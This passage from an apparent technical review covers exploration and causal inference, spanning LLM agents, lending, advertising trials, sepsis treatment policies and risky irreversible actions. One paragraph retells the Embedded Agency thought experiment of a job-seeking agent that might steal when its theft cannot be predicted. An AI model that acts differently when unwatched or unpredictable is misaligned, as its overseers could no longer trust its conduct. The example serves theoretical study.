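A behaviour that the model never produces cannot enter a group. If a model sees a prompt 80 times and gives eight answers each time, a behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand per answer has about a 47 per cent chance of appearing at least once. Training also increases the probability of behaviours that have already succeeded, which leaves less probability for everything else.

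Ye and colleagues found that task training raised the average success rate of Qwen3-4B from 23.4 to 73.9 per cent and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 24.9 to 68.4 per cent. The share of facts that the models discovered when left to explore fell by about a third for Qwen3-4B and by more than two-fifths for Qwen2.5-7B. In the science laboratory, Qwen2.5-7B explored for an average of 63 steps before training and seven after it. Agents trained only on tasks tended to repeat the same invalid action when they failed, and they never recovered from an error.

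This narrowing depends on what the training rewards. Ye and colleagues also trained the models on five parts ordinary tasks to one part free exploration, with a reward for each new fact. Success on ordinary tasks rose a little further, to 77.2 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 70.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Exploring first now helped both models by about two percentage points, whereas it had slightly hurt the versions trained only on tasks. In failed runs, the rate of repeated actions was 25 per cent, compared with 63 per cent after task training alone.

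### Designing experiments

An agent has to compare actions as well as try them to identify an effect. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 13 models over 3,802 runs. Each run has an outcome, Y, and other variables with meaningless names, so that the model cannot rely on general knowledge. The model has a budget for buying observations and randomised experiments. It must find the variables that directly affect Y and estimate the size of each effect.

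Direct effects are harder to find than total effects. Suppose that raising X by one unit raises Z by 2, raising Z by one unit raises Y by 3, and X has no direct effect on Y. If an experimenter raises X by one unit and lets Z change, Y rises by 6. To discover that X has no direct effect on Y, the experimenter has to hold Z fixed while changing X, which Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment.

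Claude Sonnet 4.6 could usually interpret such evidence when it received it. It found the exact set of direct causes in 14 of 15 cases when given controlled experiments on every candidate, and in 9 of 15 when given experiments that left the other variables free. But it rarely produced the right evidence itself. Across all the models, Liu and colleagues attributed 94.5 per cent of errors to the choice of experiments and the rest to the interpretation of adequate evidence. A standard statistical procedure succeeded in 299 of 300 trials at the default budget, so the budget does not explain the errors.

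The 94.5 per cent figure partly reflects the scoring, which counted a variable as untested if a model reached a wrong conclusion about it by analysing observations. Observations can identify direct effects in this benchmark, however, because it has no hidden variables. The benchmark is also stricter than a side-effect penalty usually needs to be. A robot's managers want to know how many more vases will break if it goes east, including any broken by a draught that the robot sets off. An ordinary randomised experiment identifies that total effect. For this purpose, failing to test a variable is the more serious error. It accounted for 69 per cent of errors in systems without intermediate variables like Z, and 42 per cent in systems with them.

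Giving one agent a budget 125 times larger raised its rate of exactly correct answers from 17 to 78 per cent but did little to improve its experiments. It now tested every candidate, but even with the largest budget it ran a controlled experiment in only 15 per cent of runs. Limiting how much data it could buy at once changed its methods more, raising the share of runs with a controlled experiment from 22 to 73 per cent and the rate of correct answers from 21 to 64 per cent.

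Written instructions also helped three models that had never run a controlled experiment. After receiving a five-step procedure, they ran between 2.7 and 4.5 controlled experiments per problem and gave exactly correct answers 87, 73 and 40 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent without the procedure. Two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted scored only 60 and 53 per cent, so running such experiments was not enough to ensure correct answers.

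Neither a model's size nor its price predicts its skill. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper range, scored 91 per cent on a harder set of problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 36 per cent. A correct answer is also a weak sign that a model gathered the evidence needed to support it. On 15 shared problems, the two weakest models gathered enough experimental evidence to settle only 2 and 5 per cent of the possible causes, yet gave exactly correct answers 13 and 33 per cent of the time.

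### Choosing at random

An agent with a good plan for an experiment may still fail to carry it out if the plan requires random choices. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models guarding four servers to choose one to inspect, each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times in separate conversations. An attacker who knows how often the guard inspects each server will attack the one it inspects least. If the guard chooses each server with equal probability, the attack succeeds 75 per cent of the time. It would have succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 per cent against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each of which almost never inspected one of the servers.

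An agent like this would produce a misleading log. Suppose an analyst believes the agent chose each server a quarter of the time, when it chose one of them only once in a thousand times. Importance weighting would multiply each outcome for that server by 4 instead of 1,000, so the server's estimated average outcome would be 250 times too small.

The choices also depended on irrelevant details. When asked to pick at random from left, right, up, down and fire, models tended to choose "up". When the list began with "up" and "down" instead, they tended to choose "left" or "right". If the order of the options varies with the situation, the action will too, and overlap may fail, as in the advertising example.

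Reading an action's probability directly from the policy is harder when a language model reasons before acting, because the reasoning may already have determined the choice before the model states it. The probability of the final word then mostly measures how reliably the model repeats its decision, rather than how likely it was to reach that decision.

Training after the initial text-prediction stage may make the problem worse. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of Qwen3-8B to give a random digit without reasoning. The base version gave each digit a probability between about 5 and 14 per cent. The fully trained version gave one digit 66 per cent and another 31 per cent. Changing the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words did not solve the problem.

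Models did much better when they received a random number and only had to convert it into a choice. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could do this for ten equally likely digits. Letting a model write and run its own code was less dependable. Gemini models wrote suitable programs, but the system running them apparently reset its random-number generator each time, so the same results recurred. Telling the model to initialise the generator from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction. It is safer to draw the random number outside the model and record each action with its probability.

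## Evidence from deployed decision systems

In an experiment, researchers can check what an agent has learned by letting it try the actions missing from its data. Lenders, advertising platforms, hospitals and language-model services often learn from records of their own decisions without this check. Those records usually lack the cases that would reveal errors in the resulting estimates. Much of the evidence about the size of these errors comes from organisations that also made some decisions at random.

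### Loans that nobody made

A lender must approve a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies a lender that gains 1 − c when a borrower repays and loses c when a borrower defaults. The lender should approve anyone whose probability of repaying is above c.

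Suppose a lender gains 0.3 on each repaid loan and loses 0.7 on each default, and applicants with credit scores between 600 and 650 repay 80 per cent of the time. A loan to one of them would earn 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.1 on average. If the lender approves only scores above 650, its log contains no such loans, so a model that predicts that all these applicants will default fits the log as well as one that predicts their true repayment rate. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that when a fixed threshold excludes a group worth approving, at least one of the policies that score best on the resulting log still excludes that group.

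Retraining may not help, because many learning algorithms change their decisions only when they find mistakes in their training data. If everyone above the lender's approval threshold repays, the data contain no mistakes, so the threshold never falls. More generally, suppose the first threshold is too strict and each update has at most a 1 per cent chance of approving anyone the previous policy would have rejected. The lender then has at most about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the best policy within ten updates.

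The lender can avoid this trap by giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from any such policy, the lender can get arbitrarily close to the best policy. The lender could approve everyone its current model expects to be profitable and a random share of the rest. A fixed schedule unrelated to repayment, such as approving every twentieth applicant below the threshold, would also work.

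Kilbertus and colleagues tested the effect of a lender's starting threshold in a simulation based on US credit scores, which ranged from 300 to 820. The lender approved everyone above the threshold, fitted a model to their repayments, and then approved anyone whose predicted probability of repayment was above 70 per cent. Starting thresholds of 650 or more produced almost useless policies, however many loans the lender observed. Lower thresholds could produce nearly optimal policies, so starting with a fixed threshold does not always lead to a poor policy.

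They also compared policies over 200 rounds of simulated release decisions, using records of people arrested in Florida. The threshold policy did slightly better at first, but the randomising policies had a higher running total after about 100 rounds. No court used these policies. The simulation also treated the Florida records as complete, although they probably had a selective-labels problem too.

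The proofs leave out the cost of bad loans made while learning. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) includes this cost for a group of applicants whom the lender cannot tell apart. If the lender gives later profits less weight, its best policy is to lend until the results look bad enough, then stop for good. The policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. Like Rothschild's seller, this lender may stop by mistake and never find out. If the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, the best policy always leaves some chance of approval.

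Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66 per cent of these borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39 per cent of the 39,579 whom Monedo had approved in the usual way. Monedo had historically accepted between 20 and 40 per cent of applicants. If the 39 per cent figure is typical of those it accepted, then between 73 and 84 per cent of those it rejected would have fallen behind. Most rejections were therefore justified, but a substantial minority of the people rejected would have repaid.

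Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to check four ways of predicting how a new scoring model would perform. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean square) in predicting the share of bad borrowers among those the model would accept.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 3.6 |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole population | 3.2 |
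| Combine such weights with a model of outcomes | 11.7 |
| Fill in their outcomes at random, using prior estimates of their risk | 1.3 |

Weighting barely helped because it cannot supply outcomes for the kinds of applicants Monedo never accepted. The method that combined weights with an outcome model did worst, partly because the researchers had to adapt it to a setting where rejections have no observed outcome. The most accurate method relied on an assumption about the rejected applicants, which can be based on scores from the lender's existing model. The researchers could confirm that this assumption worked only because they had the random sample.

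Better training methods made less difference. The best method reduced the share of bad borrowers among accepted applicants from 23.9 to 22.1 per cent. Labelling every rejected applicant as bad raised the share to 31.4 per cent.

### Advertisements with and without a control group

Advertisers want to know how many purchases an advertisement caused. In a randomised trial, the platform withholds the advertisement from a control group. In an ordinary campaign, automated auctions determine who sees it, and they favour people who seem likely to respond. An analyst without a control group has to compare people who saw the advertisement with people who did not.

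Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, checked such comparisons against 663 large trials run on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The typical trial included about 7.3 million users. Many trials measured several outcomes, giving 1,673 effects to estimate. For each effect, the researchers set the control group aside and tried to recover the trial's result using only the users who were eligible to see the advertisement. They had more than 5,000 features describing the users and campaigns, including Facebook's own predictions of who would respond.

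The researchers tried two methods. Matching compares users who saw the advertisement with users who did not but had a similar estimated probability of seeing it. Double machine learning combines a model of who sees the advertisement with a model of who responds. They reported the results as *lift*, the percentage by which the advertisement raised the response rate among those who saw it. If 1.1 per cent of them bought something and 1 per cent would have done so anyway, the lift is 10 per cent.

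| Outcome | Median lift in the trials | Median estimate, double machine learning | Median estimate, matching | Median error, double machine learning, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 |

The last column is the median size of the error in individual cases, which is larger than the gap between the medians because errors in opposite directions do not cancel. The difference between the estimate and the trial's result was statistically significant in 75 per cent of cases for double machine learning and 89 per cent for matching. Errors this large could easily change a decision. An advertiser that needs a 10 per cent lift in purchases to break even would keep paying for a campaign with an estimated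 lift of 24 per cent, even if the true lift was 5 per cent.

Both methods usually improved on a simple comparison of people who did and did not see the advertisement. Double machine learning did so in about four-fifths of cases, but removed at least 80 per cent of the error in only 20 per cent of cases for early steps, 42 per cent for middle steps and 31 per cent for final steps.

Gordon and colleagues attribute the problem to a failure of exchangeability. Each auction uses information that the platform does not keep for later analysis, so even the platform's own staff cannot adjust for it. Missing overlap does not seem to be the main problem, because two similar people may differ in whether they see an advertisement when one is offline, the advertiser has used up its daily budget, or one stops scrolling too soon.

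This suggests that better logs could help more than better models. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which Tunuguntla accurately recovered the result of a randomised trial from detailed records of individual bids. Tunuguntla had to build a bidding system to get those records. A platform the size of Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points. Gordon and colleagues doubt that a company could justify the cost of storing all this data when it could run trials instead.

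### Treatment policies for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Researchers have often used hospital records to learn a policy for when to give each treatment and how much. They usually allow five dose levels of each, so the policy chooses among 25 combinations every four hours. To estimate how patients would fare under a new policy, they can use importance weighting, which relies on patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the policy advises.

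Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned a treatment policy from four-fifths of a set of 19,275 intensive-care patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 had received the advised treatment throughout their stay. These 25 stayed about 15 hours on average, compared with 52 hours for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for a patient's condition matched the treatment of only 167 patients throughout their stay.

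With so few matches, bad policies can score well. One method Gottesman and colleagues tried gave its highest score to a policy of never treating anyone. Patients who received neither treatment were already less ill, and doctors almost never leave the sickest patients untreated, so the log had few deaths that could count against the policy. The learned policy had a similar flaw, because it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat these patients aggressively and many still die. The algorithm had no data on what happens to them without treatment, so it favoured an option with no recorded failures.

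A model fitted to the records was no more reliable. It valued the learned policy at about 70, on a scale where 50 would mean that every patient survived a stay of average length. Some researchers had instead compared the doctors' doses with the recommended ones and found that patients did best when the two were close. Gottesman and colleagues found much the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. The pattern arose mainly because sicker patients receive larger doses.

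In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers of the AI Clinician, a system for recommending sepsis treatment, agreed with critics that little can be inferred where the system and the doctors disagree, whichever of them is right. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) leaves out this kind of evaluation, partly because a policy of never treating critically ill patients could score very well. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) considers only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200.

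*Effective sample size* measures how much information remains after weighting. Gottesman and colleagues simply count the patients whose weight is above zero. A stricter formula, which *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends for systems in commercial use, also takes account of unequal weights:

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of case i. If ten patients all have the same weight, nₑ is 10. If one has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1, nₑ is 100² / (91² + 9), or about 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient.

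The problem persists in recent work. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to propose treatments that doctors might choose, and used a second model to select among them. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, they estimated that the resulting policy would score 0.214 higher than the doctors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. But that estimate had an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 patients, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight.

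Even a network that Pei and colleagues trained only to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of 2.46, because small differences between the network and the doctors at each step multiply over a patient's stay. Two methods of estimating this network's value gave −0.48 and +0.58. The second method relied entirely on a fitted model, and its narrow confidence interval, from 0.57 to 0.60, did not allow for errors in that model. The first method gave a value of 1.14 for another policy, although the highest possible value is 1.

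At a second site, Pei and colleagues blended each policy with the doctors' estimated behaviour to limit the weights. They evaluated the 571 patients there in three groups of about 190, and the effective sample size of the imitating network stayed above 97 in every group at every step. Selecting among the network's proposals with the second model had seemed to raise its value at the first site, but made almost no difference at the second (+0.01, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.06). This does not prove that the earlier gain was not real, because the patients were different, the policies at the second site chose only the vasopressor dose, and blending makes all policies more alike. Pei and colleagues state that their figures are not identified treatment effects or changes in mortality.

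### Queries that only one model answered

Many language-model services use a router to send each query to one of several models. Suppose a router sends the hardest 30 per cent of queries to a large model and the rest to a small one, which answers 90 per cent of its queries correctly. The service's operators want to know how well the small model would do if it answered everything. The small model answered none of the hard queries in the log, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 63 per cent (0.7 × 0.9), if it got all of them wrong, to 93 per cent (63 + 30), if it got all of them right. Retraining the router on this log would not narrow the range.

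If the router sometimes sends similar queries to different models, analysts can try to correct for how it chose. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) trains a new router on logs in which only one model answered each query, and adjusts for the old router's preferences. The adjustment relies on exchangeability, and Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and other recorded context are enough to ensure it.

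Random routing would remove this doubt. *RouterWorld* (2026) tests a new router that learns from a log where each query went to a model chosen uniformly at random. In a second test, the router learns in stages from a stream of queries, and its own choices determine which results it sees. Both tests are simulations in which the researchers had already stored every model's result for each query and revealed only the chosen model's.

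Such a simulation is possible because a service can give the same query to two models, whereas a lender cannot both approve and reject the same application. A language-model service can therefore fill many of the gaps in its log by running old queries through the other model. This costs money, and it shows only whether the new answer is correct, not what the user would have done after reading it, such as asking a follow-up question or giving up.

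### Estimates that nobody has checked

The Facebook trials show that log-based estimates can be badly wrong even with rich data and modern methods. The trials are less useful for correcting estimates from campaigns that had no trial. Gordon and colleagues found that errors tended to be smaller when a campaign sought new customers instead of people who had already dealt with the advertiser, when few people would have responded without the advertisement, and when a larger share of eligible users never saw it. But the average error remained large even under favourable conditions.

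The direction of the error also varied. Most estimates were too high, but an advertiser could not reliably correct its own estimate by dividing it by a typical factor. In one group of trials, the median lift for early steps such as page views was 127 per cent, while the middle half of the double machine learning estimates ranged from −27 to 930 per cent. The advertisers in the study had also chosen to run trials, and Gordon and colleagues warn that advertisers who do not may differ from them in several ways.

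Lenders face a similar difficulty. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, judging a scoring model only by accepted applicants was more misleading when the lender accepted fewer people. In the main simulation, this method estimated that 1.4 per cent of accepted borrowers would default, but the true figure was 21 per cent. A selective lender therefore has more reason to distrust its own records, though the size of the error depends on how the rejected applicants would have behaved.

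An effective sample size of 2 is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but it does not show whether the estimate is too high or too low. Effective sample size measures only how evenly the weights are spread, so an estimate with a large one can still be inaccurate if exchangeability fails, as it did in the Facebook data.

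## How much exploration is enough, and what it costs

Random loans and control groups exposed the errors described in the last section. The robot's managers could collect the same kind of evidence by sending it west on some trips chosen at random. To estimate a success rate p to within a margin m, with 95 per cent confidence, they need about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

trips. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so a margin of 5 percentage points takes at most about 384 westward trips. If the robot goes west 1 per cent of the time, it has to make 38,400 deliveries to collect them. At fifty a day, that takes just over two years. A margin of 1 point would take 25 times as long.

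Exploring more often shortens the wait but doesn't change the number of westward trips. At 10 per cent, the robot would finish in 77 days. If the west corridor is dangerous, the same number of vases break there at either rate, but they break sooner at the higher one. If the west corridor is safer, exploring slowly means two years of avoidable breakages in the east.

The effect of going east also depends on the eastern survival rate, but 38,000 eastward trips are enough to estimate it almost exactly. Choosing the route by coin toss on every trip would be faster still. Both rates would then be uncertain, so the robot would need 768 trips by each route, but it could make them all in a month.

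These figures are for an average over all situations. If the managers want a separate answer for each of ten equally common situations, they need 384 westward trips in each, which takes 384,000 deliveries in total at 1 per cent exploration. A situation that arises on one trip in a hundred would take 3.84 million deliveries by itself. Assuming that similar situations have similar outcomes can reduce these numbers, but it carries the risks already described.

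### Ruling out rare harms

Suppose the managers want to show that going west injures someone on fewer than one trip in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of n trips without an injury would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 trips. So 3,000 harmless trips support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. If the robot goes west on 1 per cent of deliveries, it would need 300,000 deliveries, or more than sixteen years, to make that many trips. If one injury occurs along the way, it would need about 4,700 trips west.

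A limit on the total rate of harm is also a limit on the harm the action adds, but it is little help when the same harm often happens for other reasons. If 1 per cent of vases break whatever the robot does, the managers have to detect an increase over that background rate. Estimating the increase to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 trips, even if they know the background rate exactly.

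### Which effect each design identifies

Experiments with the same number of westward trips can measure different things.

| Design | Example | Effect it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random actions | The robot tosses a coin for its route on 2 per cent of trips | A single departure from the usual policy, averaged over the situations the robot meets |
| Exploration aimed at uncertain effects | The robot goes west more often while its estimate for that corridor is uncertain | The same, if every action keeps a known probability above zero |
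| Randomisation at chosen decision points | The robot tosses a coin on weekday mornings only | The action's effect at those points, with the usual behaviour afterwards |
| Alternation over time | The robot runs east-only and west-only software in different weeks | A whole policy, including how people adjust to it within the week |
| Trials in a simulator or a restorable copy | An experimenter runs both routes from the same saved state | The action's effect in the copy, which matches the real effect only if the copy is faithful |

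Uniform exploration provides little evidence about sustained changes. If the robot departs from its usual policy at 1 per cent of junctions, two particular departures in a row happen about once in 10,000 runs.

By choosing the decision points, the managers can run trials when a breakage would cost little or when someone is watching. Bareinboim and colleagues treat the choice of where to intervene as a separate learning problem. They also describe experiments that take account of the action an agent first intended. If a robot with a varied policy logs its intended route before a coin toss overrides it, the managers can estimate the effect of going east for only the trips on which it intended to go east.

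Alternating policies by week requires more trips, because trips in the same week share weather, visitors and cleaners. If outcomes within a week have a correlation of ρ and each week has m trips, the number of trips needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 350 trips a week and a correlation of only 0.01, that factor is about 4.5. The managers would then need about 1,720 westward trips instead of 384, or about five weeks of going west. They should also randomise the order of the weeks, since strict alternation might coincide with a fortnightly cleaning rota.

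An experimenter with a simulator can run thousands of trials without breaking a real vase. Both routes can also start from the same saved state, so differences between starting situations don't affect the comparison. A later section covers how faithfully researchers can restore the state of a language-model agent.

### Aiming exploration where actions matter

Random exploration is wasteful when an agent's actions seldom affect anything. A robot arm waving above a table gets no data about moving a block until it touches the block. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimate how much the arm can influence an object in each situation. They train a network to predict the object's next position, s′, from the situation s and the action a, and calculate

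C(s) = Eₐ[ KL( P(s′ | s, a) ‖ P(s′ | s) ) ],

where KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. C(s) is zero if the object moves in the same way whatever the arm does. To explore, the arm draws a set of random actions and takes the one whose predicted result differs most from the average prediction.

In a simulated task of picking up an object and moving it, 30 per cent of the arm's actions were exploratory. When these actions were chosen by estimated influence instead of at random, the arm needed about half as much experience to perform equally well. In a separate test, a bonus for reaching situations where it had influence helped the arm reach a 60 per cent success rate four times faster.

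These results measure how fast the arm learned a task, not how precisely anyone could estimate an effect. C(s) shows whether the arm can affect the object in a situation, but not whether a particular action did. An arm that moves away from an object within its reach still counts as having influence, because a different action would have moved the object. Seitzer and colleagues also assume that the arm observes the full state and that its designers have listed the separate objects. They can infer that the arm has no influence only if its policy gives every action some chance of being chosen. If the object were a vase, their exploration rule would favour the actions expected to disturb it most.

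More recent evidence also favours choosing experiments deliberately. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) compared rules for choosing the next experiment on about 60 systems of equations with unknown constants. Each rule picked one of eleven extra runs, which differed in their starting conditions. The researchers then added 1 per cent noise to the data and measured the error in the recovered constants. With a random choice, the median error was 3.05 times that of the best available run when they observed every variable, and 4.69 times when they observed only one. Picking the run on which plausible models disagreed most reduced these figures to 1.56 and 1.45. A-optimal design, which minimises the total expected squared error in the constants, typically found the best run, but the test favoured it because the researchers scored the rules on almost the same quantity.

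Aimed exploration can bias simple averages, as *Online Multi-Armed Bandits with Adaptive Inference* points out. Suppose the vase survives 90 per cent of westward trips, and a robot makes a second westward trip only if the first goes well. One robot in ten breaks the vase on its first trip, records a survival rate of zero and stops. The other nine record an average of 95 per cent over their two trips. Across many such robots, the average recorded rate is 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent, below the true 90 per cent. If the robots had sometimes made a second trip after a breakage, with a known probability, importance weighting could have removed the bias.

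### Acting well and measuring precisely

Once an agent has found the better action, each further trial of the worse one brings an average loss, and the total of these losses is the agent's cumulative regret. Suppose the vase survives 70 per cent of eastward trips and 90 per cent of westward ones. Each eastward trip then breaks an average of 0.2 more vases than a westward one, so 384 eastward trips break about 77 extra vases. Halving the margin of error would take 1,536 trips and raise the extra breakages to about 307.

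In general, if each trial of the worse action costs Δ and its outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, then after n trials the regret R is Δn and the standard error is σ/√n. It follows that

R · (standard error)² = Δσ².

A better estimation method cannot remove this trade-off. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) outlines another two-worlds proof, in which the worlds differ slightly in the results of an action that a low-regret policy seldom takes. In *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023) call an experiment Pareto optimal if no change can improve its precision without increasing regret, or reduce regret without losing precision. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) extends this analysis to agents that choose several actions at once.

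Policies designed only to minimise regret produce very little data about inferior actions. A classic result of Lai and Robbins implies that the best such policies would send the robot east about 6.5 × ln N times in N trips, if N is large. In a million trips, the robot would go east about 90 times, enough to estimate the eastern survival rate to within about 9 percentage points. In a trillion trips, it would go east only about 180 times.

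The managers could instead decide how much precision matters relative to losses, and minimise a weighted sum of the standard error and the average loss per trip, Δn/N. If they weight the two equally, and σ is 0.5 and Δ is 0.2, the sum is smallest with about 116 trips by the worse route out of 1,000, or 464 out of 8,000. With eight times as many trips in total, both terms are half as large, so the sum shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3). *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) proves that three adaptive methods achieve this rate for the paper's own combined objective, without knowing the average outcomes or their variability in advance.

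Adapting the experiment as results arrive can help even when precision is the only goal. Lin and colleagues compare dividing N trials equally among K actions with dividing them in proportion to the standard deviations of the outcomes. The total squared error is K·Σσᵢ²/N for the equal division and (Σσᵢ)²/N for the proportional one. If repair bills have a standard deviation of £1 on one route and £9 on the other, the errors are 164/N and 100/N. Sending nine-tenths of the trips by the more variable route would give the same precision with 39 per cent fewer trips. For survival rates of 70 and 90 per cent, the reduction is only about 4 per cent. The managers would also have to use some trips to learn the standard deviations.

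The trade-off is harsher when an experimenter wants to know how an effect varies from case to case. Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Beyond ATE*, prove that if the effect depends on d features, the regret is at least of the order of

H · E^(−(2+d)/2),

ignoring logarithmic factors. E is the average squared error of the estimated effects, and H is smaller when the actions differ less, because wrong choices then cost less. Halving the typical error divides E by four. It therefore multiplies this bound on regret by 8 with one feature and by 128 with five.

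Li and colleagues also show that neither a conventional randomised trial nor pure regret minimisation is the best compromise. A conventional trial keeps assigning an action even to groups for whom it is clearly worse. Pure regret minimisation reaches a point where giving up more precision no longer reduces regret. Their method first divides the cases into groups and looks for the better action in each, then runs a small randomised trial within every group. Whatever the size of these trials, the experimenter finally adopts a policy that is about as good as possible. Finding the better action therefore takes less exploration than measuring how much better it is, but a side-effect penalty requires that measurement.

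Regret also leaves out some of the harms of exploration. In 2000, Amazon randomly varied the prices of DVDs to learn how demand responded. According to Li and colleagues, customers who found out that others were paying less accused the company of price discrimination, and its reputation suffered lasting damage.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The arithmetic above assumes that the agent can continue after a bad result. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving the 3,000 trials needed to rule out a risk of that size.

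Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that sufficiently ambitious learners cannot escape this danger. Their agent is guaranteed to become optimal in any environment a computer program could describe, including one with random events. "Optimal" means that its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from the situation it has reached. If the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action that brings almost the maximum reward for ever, then with probability one the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has that ability.

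The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it has tried one a hundred times and never tries it again. Its experience also fits an environment in which the next attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. To be optimal in that environment too, it has to make the attempt, and the same argument applies after every later failure. If opportunities for self-destruction keep recurring, and the relevant sequence of actions destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving m attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows.

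The theorem does not apply to agents with more modest aims. The managers want 384 westward trips rather than endless attempts at everything, and the staff can replace a broken vase. An agent may also rule out some environments in advance or decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider the second choice reasonable, but it leaves some effects unknown. For example, one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but sensibly never tested it.

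Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. The probability of handing over approaches zero because there is only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with permanent traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and three agents designed to become optimal everywhere, while handing over control on about 7 per cent of steps.

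The mentor makes only Mentee's exploration safe, so Mentee can still destroy itself while acting on its own mistaken beliefs. The mentor's caution also limits what Mentee can learn. If the mentor never enters a corridor, the log has no overlap there, and the effect of entering it remains unidentified. A mentor who acts on information that Mentee lacks would undermine exchangeability, as the demonstrator who could sense the wind did.

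### One-off actions and habits

An action taken once, unexpectedly, may have different effects from the same action taken regularly. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would never steal. A rare, random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not predict it or dismissed it as an anomaly. An agent that learned from such thefts would conclude that stealing is beneficial. But if its policy were to steal, the interviewer would see this and refuse to hire it.

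Making exploration predictable would not solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that can tell when it is about to explore may treat those occasions as a separate case and fail to apply what it learns to its ordinary decisions. Accidental variation is no better. In another of their examples, an agent that always turns left would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning at the time, so it keeps turning left.

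For the delivery robot, it is reasonable to alternate whole policies instead of randomizing single trips. Staff might ignore an occasional westward trip but move the vase once the robot starts going west every day. Random single trips would then overstate the damage from a west-only policy, while running that policy for a few weeks would include the staff's response. Each period would have to be long enough for people to notice the change, and they might still behave differently if they knew it was temporary.

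Alternation would not help the would-be guard, because an interviewer who reads the code would also see the schedule. To identify the effect of a disposition to steal, a designer would have to build some agents that steal and some that never do, and assign them to interviews at random. A single agent could not run this experiment by varying its own actions.

### Experiments that cannot settle the question

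Sometimes no permitted experiment can distinguish the hypotheses, however often the agent repeats it. Shetty and Braga-Neto built a program that checks for this before an agent spends more trials. It takes a model with unknown constants θ and calculates how each predicted measurement fᵢ responds to a small change in each constant:

Sᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ / ∂θⱼ.

The rank of this matrix is the number of independent combinations of constants that the measurements can detect, at least for small changes. If the rank is less than the number of constants, some change in the constants leaves every prediction the same.

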